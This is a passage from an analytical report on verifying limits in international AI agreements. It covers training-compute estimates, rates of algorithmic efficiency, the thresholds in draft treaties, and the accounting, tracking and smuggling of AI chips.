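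An outsider without records faces a much wider range of estimates. An analyst might conclude from satellite pictures and press reports that a site has 80,000 to 120,000 H100s, that a training run lasted 60 to 120 days, and that the chips achieved 30% to 50% of their peak performance. The lowest values give 1.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and the highest give 6.2 × 10<sup>26</sup>, five times as much. Both figures assume that all the chips worked on one model, but some may have been running experiments or serving customers. A single run may also extend over several sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) cites the example of Gemini Ultra, which Google trained across multiple data centres.

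A limit on training compute can tolerate larger errors than the 1% that the IAEA expects of a plutonium separation plant, because training runs vary so widely in the compute they use. Heim and Koessler found that the compute in notable training runs had grown about fourfold a year since 2010, so a twofold error equals six months' growth. They conclude that the exact counting method isn't critical. That is fair for roughly classifying models, but a fivefold error would leave many runs near a legal limit in dispute.

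Developers of the leading closed models, whose weights are not released, usually don't publish the number of weights or training tokens. Scher and colleagues could find confident estimates of training compute for only some of the notable models they wanted to compare. There seem to be no outside estimates for the closed frontier models of 2026. An inspectorate would need records from the developers or the chip owners to make a useful estimate for any of them.

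### Why compute became a proxy for ability

Scher and colleagues say they would rather limit training by what the finished system can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before training it. A developer can calculate the training compute in advance, and researchers have found a regular relationship between compute and performance.

The relationship is known as a scaling law. Researchers measure how badly a model predicts the next token by a number called the loss. In one widely used version of the law, the loss depends on the number of weights *N* and the number of training tokens *D*:

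loss = *E* + *A*/*N*<sup>α</sup> + *B*/*D*<sup>β</sup>

*E* is the error that would remain however large the model, since nobody can predict text perfectly. The other two terms are the errors due to limited model size and limited data. Both exponents are around 0.3, so increasing the weights and the data tenfold each, which takes a hundred times as much compute, cuts both terms roughly in half. Developers could predict these gains well enough to plan runs costing many millions of dollars.

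Heim and Koessler argue that more compute goes with lower loss, lower loss with greater ability, and greater ability with greater risk. They add that compute is easy to calculate and correlates with cost, so a compute limit spares small companies and universities. They also consider such a limit hard to evade, because a developer that cuts compute without improving its methods gets a weaker model, whereas it could lower a score on a particular test without making the model much less capable.

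Heim and Koessler acknowledge that each step from training compute to risk is only a loose correlation. Larger models have done worse than smaller ones on some tasks, although performance sometimes recovered as the models grew further. Some abilities seem to appear suddenly while the loss declines smoothly. How much harm an ability can do also depends on who wants to misuse it and how well society can defend itself. They therefore call compute "a very crude proxy for risk". They expected any further weakening of the relationship to be gradual.

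GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, was a prominent exception. It was more capable than GPT-4.5, which the company had released that February, but probably took less training compute, according to an estimate by Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also compares GPT-5 with Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI had released about a month earlier. GPT-5 performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. An inspector who ranked these models by training compute alone would have placed GPT-5 too low. Better methods and data, reinforcement learning, computing at inference and training on other models' outputs can all produce such results.

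### Better methods and data

In 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b, a small model that took about as much training compute as GPT-3 had in 2020. According to Epoch AI, it does much better than GPT-3 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects. The Chinese company Alibaba released Qwen3-30B-A3B seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B. The newer model outperformed the older one with about a tenth of the training compute.

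Researchers usually call this algorithmic progress, but Epoch AI suspects that better data accounts for most of it. Developers used to train on raw web pages. They now filter their text heavily, pay specialised firms for new material, and use existing models to write examples of the tasks they care about. An inspector who read only the training code would miss these changes.

Some improvements also reduce the compute needed by a larger factor in large runs than in small ones. Epoch AI describes experiments comparing the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. At 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP the transformer needed 6.3 times less compute to reach the same loss, and at 3 × 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP it needed 26 times less. If the trend continued to 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, the transformer would need more than 20,000 times less. This is a long extrapolation,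 since the largest experiments in the study used 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP.

The result suggests that some of the measured progress came from building larger models, which benefited more from existing inventions. If so, a treaty that capped the size of training runs would also slow the efficiency gains that could undermine the cap. Nobody has tested this, and a cap would do less to slow gains from better data.

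### Training after the main run

Pre-training is the first stage of training, on a huge body of text, and post-training is everything after it. One post-training method, reinforcement learning, adjusts the weights to make successful attempts at a problem more likely. Developers have used it to teach recent models to work through a problem in steps before answering.

In 2024 Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count only pre-training compute. Fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute as pre-training, and 14% in the largest case they knew of, apart from a small robotics model. They also thought it impractical to recalculate the total whenever someone made a small modification. But they also cite research suggesting that improvements made after pre-training, which this count leaves out, could be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute.

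Some companies have since begun using more compute for post-training. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) was published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that wants to halt work on superintelligence. In the full post, Aaron Scher says that Grok 4 used a lot of compute for post-training, though he believes the figure was below 10% of pre-training compute for most of the models he studied. Epoch AI finds too little public data to establish a trend, but it reports an estimate that early reasoning models improved on difficult science and mathematics tests by as much as they would have with about ten times more compute.

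Counting the later stages of training would correct the total, but developers could still take a model that already exists and train it further. According to Scher and colleagues, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP by mid-2025, and many of them were free to download. Their draft treaty therefore sets a separate limit of 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP for further training of older models. About 32 H100s could reach that limit in 90 days, so inspectors would have to monitor very small groups of chips to enforce it.

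### Computing while answering

Measures of training compute leave out the extra compute a model uses at inference when it reasons at length before answering. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, combines scores on ten benchmarks (sets of test questions and tasks) into an index. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 41 points on the index when it answered directly and almost 50 when it reasoned first.

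The extra work makes the small Qwen3 model mentioned above more expensive to use than its larger predecessor, because it produces many more tokens at a similar price per token. Scher thinks that inspectors worried about catastrophes can mostly ignore this expense. He cites a study in which a model found ways to exploit software flaws for about $24 per success, far less than many criminals could pay. One critic replied in the discussion of his post that the cost does matter for the hardest tasks current models can do. Limits on inference will hardly help if a dangerous task is cheap to run, but if it is expensive, a country's total stock of chips indicates how often it could do the task, even when it has kept to the limit on training.

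Scher and Thiergart warn that AI becomes much harder to govern once using existing models is dangerous, since a small model may run on a laptop.

### Learning from another model

A developer can also train a model on the outputs of a stronger one, a method called distillation. In an early demonstration, DistilBERT kept 97% of the ability of the larger model BERT while needing 3% of the training compute. The 3% is correct for DistilBERT alone but leaves out the compute used to train BERT, without which the method would not have worked.

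An inspectorate could require developers to add in the larger model's compute, but this would be hard to enforce. The larger model may belong to another company, and a developer may need only its answers to train the smaller one. Public information often doesn't show whether a model learned from a larger one. Researchers who tried to exclude such models from their studies had the same problem.

Epoch AI points out, however, that distillation makes existing abilities cheaper to reproduce but does not by itself take a developer beyond the best models. A treaty that stopped the leading developers would keep them from producing better models for others to learn from, but others could still catch up with the models that already exist.

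### How fast the compute requirement falls

Researchers have tried to combine these improvements into one number, the factor by which the compute needed for a given ability falls each year. Estimates range from about 3 to 60.

The lowest comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho and colleagues, 2024). The researchers took the scaling law above and replaced the real numbers of weights and tokens with "effective" ones that grow exponentially with time:

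*N*<sub>eff</sub> = *N* × e<sup>*g*(*Y* − *Y*<sub>0</sub>)</sup> and *D*<sub>eff</sub> = *D* × e<sup>*h*(*Y* − *Y*<sub>0</sub>)</sup>

Here *Y* is the year, *Y*<sub>0</sub> is a reference year, and *g* and *h* are the rates at which better methods get more out of the same weights and the same data. They studied only pre-training, fitting this equation to models from 2012 to 2023, and found that the compute needed for a given loss fell about threefold a year, halving every eight months or so. With updated data, Epoch AI gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 64 for this estimate.

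Other approaches have produced similar figures. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, from February 2026, quotes a guess by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, of about fourfold a year, and an estimate of threefold a year based on the falling price of using open models. The second figure measures the cost of running a model, so it only indirectly supports a figure about training.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used test results instead of loss. Most tests soon become too easy to separate the best models, so no single test covers many years. The researchers linked different tests through the models that had taken more than one of them, and placed all the models on a common scale. They then assumed that

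ability = *k* × log(compute) + *b*

where *k* is the gain from more compute and *b* the quality of the methods and data. They estimated *k* from 12 of Meta's Llama models, in three families whose members differ in size but share similar methods. With *k* fixed, they calculated *b* for the other models and watched it rise. The result was about sixfold a year, with a range of 2 to 50 depending on the family.

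The result depends heavily on *k*. Suppose two models were trained a year apart with the same compute, and the newer one scores higher by the amount we would expect from a sixfold increase in compute. If the true value of *k* were half as large, the same difference in scores would correspond to a 36-fold increase. Twelve models from a single company are little evidence for a number that affects the result this much.

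Scher used a more direct method for his estimate of 16 to 60. For each of several scores on the Artificial Analysis index, he found the models that had reached it with less compute than any earlier model. He then drew a line through those models, using Epoch AI's compute estimates for models from 2023 to 2025, and took its slope as the rate at which the compute needed for that score fell. The median fall across the scores was 16-fold a year. An average weighted toward the scores he trusted most was 57-fold, which he rounded to 60.

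Scher's results for individual scores varied from 2-fold to about 30,000-fold a year. A critic took this as a sign that the method was unreliable and suspected that a few inefficient models, such as Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, had set the starting points too high. Scher removed both and got 44 instead of 57, while the median stayed at 16. Errors in the data can have a larger effect. In an earlier version, incorrect compute figures for a few models raised the result to about 200. The method selects the models with the lowest compute, so it tends to pick those with underestimated figures.

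The estimates differ partly because the studies measure different things. The threefold figure covers an earlier period, leaves out post-training, and measures how well a model predicts text. The other two use tests of ability and include some of the gains from post-training. Ho and colleagues tried to exclude distilled models from their main estimate, while Scher included them. Ho and colleagues also measured the fall directly, much as Scher did, and got a central figure of 10, with results between 2 and 400. They considered this method less reliable than their main one.

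Scher describes his figure as a rate of catching up, meaning how quickly others can reproduce an ability that a leader has already reached. Better methods may advance the leaders more slowly than this if their compute stays the same, because someone catching up knows that the goal is possible and can learn from the leader's outputs.

Catching up is the more relevant case for an inspector looking for a hidden project, because a cheat could use distillation and every other available shortcut. This makes 3 look too low. But 60 depends heavily on a few steep lines, and test scores exaggerate progress if developers train with the tests in mind. The considered guesses are closer together than the headline results. Scher himself expects 20, with an 80% chance that it is between 2 and 200. His critic's forecast for a particular score implied a fall of about 13-fold over a year. Epoch AI's article,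 written by a contributor to some of the earlier estimates, gives a guess of 10, with an 80% chance of 2 to 50.

The differences compound quickly. The table shows how much compute a run that takes 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP today would need after two years at each rate, and how many H100s could then complete it in 90 days at 40% of their peak speed.

| Annual fall in compute needed | Compute needed after two years | H100s for a 90-day run |
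|---|---|---|
| None | 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | 32,000 |
| 3-fold | 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 3,600 |
| 6-fold | 2.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 890 |
| 10-fold | 10<sup>24</sup> | 320 |
| 16-fold | 3.9 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 130 |
| 60-fold | 2.8 × 10<sup>22</sup> | 9 |

The last row is doubtful because it requires a 3,600-fold improvement in two years, on top of the methods developers already use, and Epoch AI finds even tenfold a year hard to explain from known inventions. But the number of chips needed falls steeply at every rate. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that outside observers can find most sites with at least 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody is hiding them, and that detection gets much harder below that size. Today's 32,000-chip run would fit into a 10,000-chip site after about 13 months at threefold improvement a year, or after eight months at sixfold.

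### Limits in draft treaties

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for agreements on AI, four of which set limits on training compute. The four are the draft by Scher and colleagues, a "pause button" plan by Ananthi Al Ramiah and others, *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and others, and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*. The last column of the table is calculated from the per-chip figure above.

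| Draft | Ban on runs above | Licence or monitoring above | H100s that could reach the ban in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP | 320 |
| Al Ramiah and others | 10<sup>25</sup> | not specified | 3,200 |
| Miotti and others | 10<sup>27</sup> | 10<sup>25</sup> | 320,000 |
| Aguirre | 10<sup>27</sup> | 10<sup>25</sup> | 320,000 |

The highest compute limit in the drafts is a thousand times the lowest. If training efficiency triples each year, it would be a little over six years before a run at the lowest limit could produce what a run at the highest produces now, or two and a half years if efficiency grows 16-fold a year. There is no physical quantity, like the 8 kg of plutonium, on which to base the choice of limit.

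Scher and colleagues set their limit below the amount of compute developers were already using. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b about 5 × 10<sup>24</sup>, so the treaty would prohibit repeating either run. They wanted a margin for better algorithms, since nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous. They cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which made the naval powers scrap dozens of large warships, as a precedent for a limit below existing levels.

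Three of the drafts also restrict groups of chips, which makes the training limits harder to break. The draft by Scher and colleagues would ban keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents in one place or network outside a monitored site. At 40% of peak speed, 16 H100s would take about 18 days to reach 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, where monitoring begins, and about five years to reach the ban at 10<sup>24</sup>. Miotti and others would cap a computing cluster at 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP per second, equal to about 10,000 H100s. Such a cluster would take around eight years to reach 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, so the speed cap would restrict a single site long before the ban on total compute did. Aguirre's cap is ten times higher, and a cluster at that speed could reach the same total in under ten months.

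An agreement could lower its compute limits as better methods reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. The draft by Scher and colleagues lets the head of its technical body change the limits at once if waiting would endanger security. The change lapses after 30 days unless the agreement's Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, approves it, and either country can veto it. The draft also requires developers to report training runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and provides for tests of the resulting models. The inspectorate could then measure how ability relates to training compute instead of relying on uncertain public estimates. To slow improvements in methods, the draft would also ban much of the research that produces them.

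The draft's argument for these powers assumed that efficiency improves threefold a year. If the rate is closer to Scher's later estimate of twentyfold, the margin would run out much sooner and the council would have to agree on new cuts every few months. Lower limits are also harder to enforce. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that inspectors could still monitor known chips and track new ones as the limit fell, but would lose the ability to find hidden sites. A site with 320 H100s can reach a limit of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in three months, and it is already far smaller than the sites outsiders can find reliably. Enforcing that limit would depend on knowing where nearly all the chips had gone.

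Regulators can also have reasons to raise a limit. Heim and Koessler mention that experience may show that models just above the limit are harmless, and that cheaper computing brings more small developers under the rules each year. Society may also get better at defending itself. A treaty that only allowed limits to be lowered would eventually regulate many developers for little benefit.

Heim and Koessler propose using compute only as an "initial filter". A developer whose model crossed the limit would have to notify the authorities and test the model, and the test results would determine any further restrictions. They compare this with environmental rules in the United States, under which a certain concentration of a pollutant triggers a full risk assessment. A crude measure does less harm in this role, because a harmless model that exceeds the limit only has to be tested. Regulators could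 add other criteria, such as the number of users, to catch models that matter for reasons other than their size.

But a filter can also miss models that deserve a closer look, and all the shortcuts described above make this more likely. How much this matters depends on the agreement's purpose. If the parties are concerned about whichever systems are the most capable at the time, Scher and Thiergart suggest that it may be enough to watch the developers who use the most compute, since they benefit from better methods too and should stay ahead. If the parties want to keep a particular ability out of reach, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, missed models are a more serious problem, because the compute needed to train a model with that ability keeps falling and eventually a developer can do it without crossing the limit.

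## Keeping accounts of AI chips

Inspectors can enforce a limit on training compute only if they know where the chips are. Chips are easier to keep accounts of than plutonium powder. They are separate objects, like reactor fuel assemblies, and a stolen chip is missing from the place it came from. An inspectorate could therefore take over the nuclear balance almost unchanged:

chips unaccounted for = opening stock + chips received − chips passed on − chips retired − closing stock

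Suppose a company declares 200,000 H100s on 1 January. During the year it takes delivery of 60,000, sells 10,000 and scraps 5,000, so it should have 245,000 at the end of December. If inspectors find 244,200, then 800 are missing. A nuclear plant can explain a small gap by powder stuck in its pipes, but with chips, either the records are wrong or the chips are somewhere else. In 90 days, 800 H100s could perform about 2.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, enough to exceed the strictest limit in the draft treaties. Because a company could report working chips as scrap, inspectors would have to watch the chips being destroyed or collect the remains.

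A check much like this balance has already revealed a gap. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) quotes press reports on Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that rents out computing. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 of Nvidia's AI chips, usually called GPUs (graphics processing units), since its founding in 2023. When Nvidia catalogued the company's equipment, it found the equivalent of some 86,000. The missing 50,000 were mostly recent models, with the combined computing power of about 111,000 H100s. They may have gone to China, which would break American export rules, but nobody has proved it, and Epoch AI's model includes the possibility that none did.

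### From factory to rack

New chips are easier to account for than old ones because so few companies can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a supply chain with several bottlenecks. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes almost all advanced processors. Three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make the high-bandwidth memory that supplies an AI chip with data fast enough to keep it from sitting idle. TSMC also dominates the advanced packaging that joins processor and memory into one unit.

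*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) proposes inspecting chip factories to establish how many chips they produce. Inspectors could check one company's records against another's. An H100 has five working stacks of high-bandwidth memory, so 100,000 H100s use 500,000 stacks. A packaging plant that reported making that many but had received 700,000 stacks would have to explain the other 200,000. The two figures wouldn't match exactly, because assembly spoils some stacks.

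A registry would record each chip's serial number and type when it left the packaging plant. Later entries would add its server, its owner, the address of the data centre, and any move, repair or destruction. In the system Koopmanschap and Barten describe, authorities would normally refuse transfers to anyone outside the agreement and would halt production at any factory they could not track. Customs records would provide another check. Wasil and colleagues suggest looking for a surge in chip imports far beyond what a region's declared sites need, though a country could evade this check by making its own chips or using older ones.

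Parts of such a registry are beginning to appear for other reasons. In November 2026 Malaysia's trade minister said data centres there would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

Koopmanschap and Barten think tracking production would be enough for now to control new chips, since nobody could secretly build a factory for the most advanced ones. As better methods reduce the compute a dangerous model needs, simpler factories would do, and these would be easier to hide. But they would still be larger than the data centres their chips went into, so hidden data centres would become the problem first. Koopmanschap and Barten consider only the engineering, not the legal, commercial and sovereignty obstacles, which would be considerable for an inspectorate that needed access to factories in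 Taiwan, South Korea and China.

### How many chips there are

Nobody kept such a registry while companies were selling the chips now in use, so outsiders have to estimate the opening stock. Koopmanschap and Barten use figures from Epoch AI, which estimated a world total of 20.2 million chips and could name the owners of 15.7 million. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to Chinese owners as a group and 3.36 million to smaller companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten suppose that much of the 3.36 million is traceable too, which would leave "on the order of a million chips unaccounted for". They don't show how they reached that number, so it is best read as a guess.

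The figures given in "chips" are almost certainly in H100-equivalents, so the actual number of chips would be different. According to Epoch AI's smuggling report, 300,000 H100-equivalents would be about a quarter of the computing power China had bought legally or made itself by the end of 2025. That implies a total of about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, close to the 1.12 million "chips" here.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* relies mainly on company accounts, analysts' estimates and press reports. Most of its 90% confidence intervals span a factor of about two. Its figures are most reliable for Nvidia and least reliable for Amazon's own chips. Some errors cancel out in the total, but a million missing chips would be only 5% of that total, too few for this method to detect. The estimate also doesn't subtract retired chips or include unsold stock. An inspectorate with the factories' own records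 could make a far better estimate.

An inspector may know who owns a chip without knowing where it is. Epoch AI has identified the owners of 78% of the total, but its catalogue of large data centres covers only 15% of it.

This world total is already well out of date, but there seems to be no newer one. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of them in the third quarter of 2026, twice the supposed missing million. If the world's stock grew at the same rate as sales, it would reach about 50 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026.

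This growth makes the unrecorded opening stock less important over time. If a registry covered every chip made from now on and total computing power kept growing 2.5-fold a year, the older chips would make up 40% of it after one year and 16% after two. But the older chips could still do as much computing as before, and an absolute limit on training runs would not rise with the world's stock.

### What a missing million could compute

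A million H100-equivalents could perform about 3 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP in 90 days, at the roughly 3.1 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP per chip used earlier. The table compares that total with the bans in the draft treaties. The last column shows the smallest share of the 20.2 million that could reach each limit in 90 days.

| Draft | Ban on runs above | Runs of that size a missing million could complete in 90 days | Share of the world's stock needed for one |
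|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | 3,100 | 0.0016% |
| Al Ramiah and others | 10<sup>25</sup> | 310 | 0.016% |
| Miotti and others; Aguirre | 10<sup>27</sup> | 3 | 1.6% |

A world chip count accurate to 1%, which is what the IAEA expects of a plutonium separation plant, might barely support a limit of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP. Under the strictest limit, inspectors would have to notice the loss of one chip in 63,000, if all the missing chips ended up together.

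The million chips that outsiders can't trace are more likely to be scattered among many owners, most with nothing to hide, than gathered in one place. Koopmanschap and Barten treat the million as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster, and a cluster that size would need about a gigawatt of power, which is hard to conceal. But the 320 chips needed for a run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP could be almost anywhere.

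### Checking the count

An inspector can read the serial numbers in a data centre and compare them with the registry, but a cheat could put a real number on a dummy chip. A cryptographic check is harder to fool. The manufacturer stores a secret key inside each chip, the inspector sends the chip a random number, and the chip uses the key to compute a reply that no other chip could give. Avellar (2026) notes in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that chips already have this ability, called attestation.

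Inspectors wouldn't need to check every chip. If 1,000 chips were missing from a site with 100,000, a random sample of about 300 serial numbers would include at least one of the missing chips 95% of the time. To detect the loss of 320 chips with the same confidence, inspectors would need to check about 940. Sampling cannot reveal chips that were never on the list of serial numbers.

Avellar considers site visits effective, but so expensive and labour-intensive that governments should reserve them for risky cases. Video inspections cost less but are easier to fake, for example with AI-generated footage. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the American agency that enforces export controls, lacks staff and modern technology. Avellar suggests that exporters or accredited private auditors could do the checks, but no system for accrediting auditors exists yet.

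Inspectors also need to visit at short notice, because an owner with enough warning can borrow chips to fill a gap. Even a well-timed inspection proves little about the following month. In one alleged smuggling case listed by Epoch AI, an order of 2,400 chips placed through a broker was large enough to trigger a mandatory inspection by Nvidia staff.

An inspector could seal a rack of servers and, if the seal is intact at the next visit, accept the rack's contents without checking every chip again. Seals are an old and cheap technology, but AI chips fail fairly often, and technicians have to open racks to replace them. Seals would therefore work better on chips in storage or out of service than on a cluster in use.

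The newest method checks a chip's location by measuring how quickly it replies. A server at a known place sends the chip a question that only it can answer, and measures the time until the reply arrives. Light travels about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre, and the signal has to go both ways, so:

greatest possible distance = 100 km × delay in milliseconds

If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it must be within 1,000 km, which rules out mainland China. With several servers, inspectors can narrow the chip's location to the area within range of all of them. Detours and slow equipment can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but nothing can make it seem closer unless someone has extracted its secret key. A smuggler with the key could send the chip to Shenzhen and have an ordinary computer in Singapore answer in its place.

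The check can often identify the country a chip is in, but not the building. Hanoi is about 150 km from the Chinese border, so a chip there would have to reply within 1.5 milliseconds to prove it was not in China, which leaves little room for ordinary network delays. Avellar points out that the method also gives limited information about chips in transit or in a warehouse. These limits matter less for export controls, which aim to keep chips out of certain countries, than for a treaty, because a government could move chips from a declared site to a secret one across town and still pass the test.

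Avellar includes this check among the methods that could be in place within about a year. The chip industry has given conflicting accounts of whether it is feasible. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade group, called mandatory tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Nvidia, one of the association's members, took a different view in private. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports a tracking law, said the company's representatives had told him "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for confirmation.

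### How many chips smugglers take

Smuggling into China suggests how many chips can leave legal channels when nobody keeps a registry. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate would be about a third of China's computing power and 3% of the world's.

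The researchers estimated the quantity in two ways. The first began with known cases of chips leaving legal channels, mostly from indictments and press investigations, which add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Half of that comes from a single case, in which American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of equipment. The prosecutors explicitly claim that servers worth $510 million reached China. Most of the allegations on the list have yet to be proved in court. The researchers reduced the total to account for false or exaggerated claims and for chips that may never have arrived, then increased it to account for undiscovered cases. They assumed that the authorities and the press had found about a quarter of the trade, but allowed for anything from 10% to 80%, and arrived at an estimate of 530,000 H100-equivalents.

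The second method started from sales inside China, where selling these chips is legal. Reporters had found dozens of dealers. Many sold dozens of chips a month, and several mentioned deals involving hundreds or thousands. Multiplying the number of dealers by the sales per dealer, then adding something for people who bought without a dealer, gave an estimate of 700,000 chips.

The weakest part of the first method is its discovery rate of a quarter, which the researchers based partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud. Smuggling may be quite different. The second method depends heavily on a few very large dealers. The researchers combined the two methods by averaging random draws from each, and they acknowledge that this narrows the interval. Because both methods use some of the same cases, the combined interval is probably too narrow.

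| Estimate | Period | Central figure (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for a New American Security | 2024 | 103,000 | 13,000–599,000 |
| ChinaTalk | to the end of 2025 | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | to the end of 2025 | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million |

The agreement between the two later estimates is weaker evidence than it looks, because their methods overlap. ChinaTalk, a publication on Chinese technology, built on the 2024 estimate by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, and Epoch AI modelled the dealers in much the same way. Still, even at Epoch AI's lower figure of 290,000, the chips could perform about 9 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in 90 days, close to the highest limit in the draft treaties.

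Smuggled chips also distort the ownership figures. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* leaves them out of its total for China, but the chipmakers sold them and presumably reported the income, so they must be in the world total under another owner's name.

### Tracking laws and China's objections

The Chip Security Act, an American bill that Foster supports, would make tracking compulsory for exported chips. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that a House committee passed in March 2026. Within a year of the act becoming law, the government would have to require a security mechanism that can reliably show whether a chip has gone to a forbidden destination. The Commerce Department could choose location signals, but it could also settle for "periodic on-site audits" or, as Newsroom America reports, statements by the companies themselves. Rehman, a blogger who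 admits to having no legal training, objects that "periodic" doesn't require surprise visits. The objection is fair, since the bill would allow a system that relied on announced inspections.

In early December 2026 the bill was close to passing. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, along with two other bills that would restrict exports of chips and chipmaking equipment. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, but had not yet voted on this one.

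The act would cover chips sent abroad, but Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States. A treaty would have to cover those chips too, because China would be unlikely to accept inspections of its own data centres if American ones were exempt.

China has already objected to tracking. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market, and cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking functions. Nvidia denied that its chips contained any back doors. The complaint is reasonable insofar as it is about a device that a rival government requires and an American company controls. A treaty could meet part of it by letting both sides examine the design and run the servers that measure the delays. But any system that reports where chips are would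 also show a rival which sites to spy on or strike with missiles, and better engineering would not remove that concern.

### Rented chips

The owner of a chip is often not its user. OpenAI and Anthropic own very few of the chips they use and rent the rest from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, less than a fifth of the world total. An inspector with a complete and accurate list of owners would still not know who was training what, and most of the computing power on the list would belong to companies with other uses for it.

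Companies can also rent chips across borders. A Chinese company can use chips in Malaysia without importing any, and BIS had long advised that export rules did not apply to providing computing power as a service. Under a rule the agency released on 16 November 2026, a supplier now needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will provide a large amount of computing power to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or one of about 20 other countries.

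The rule measures this in "total processing performance", a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its total is nearly 16,000. The threshold is 12 million, or about 750 H100s. At 40% of their peak speed, 750 H100s would take 39 days to reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, the strictest draft treaty limit. A company could therefore break that limit while staying just below the American threshold.

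The threshold applies to one data centre or to several linked ones. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that sites count as linked if they share resources or workloads as a unified whole, and that the rule also covers customers who train models on behalf of Chinese companies. If a data centre won't identify its customers, the supplier is presumed to know of a forbidden use. Providers that were already above the threshold when the rule took effect on 19 November have 90 days to obtain a licence.

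The resulting records would help an inspectorate link chips to the people using them. Cloud companies already collect much of this information for billing, including the type of chip, the hours used and the network connections. Ansari rates this method as ready for use. But each company has records of only its own customers, so a developer that wanted to avoid attention could rent 500 chips from each of several providers. None of them would know about the other rentals unless someone combined their records.

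The rule may also face a challenge in court. BIS had supported a bill to extend its powers to remote access, apparently because it believed it needed the legislation, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

### Chips outside the count

A registry that started at TSMC would miss the chips that China makes for itself. Huawei is the best known of the Chinese manufacturers, and Epoch AI counts all of Huawei's AI chips as going to Chinese customers. The quantities are modest for now. Epoch AI estimates that about 10% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in China, counting chips made there. A large Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

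But China is becoming less dependent on American chips, by choice as well as by force. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said in November 2026 that Chinese companies were ordering few H200s, the most advanced Nvidia chip they could buy with a licence, while China developed its own (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). He thought China was "probably many years behind". Nvidia has since stopped selling the H200 in China, according to Eastland. The fewer American chips China uses, the less American tracking will reveal about it, so inspectors would need to count chips at Chinese factories.

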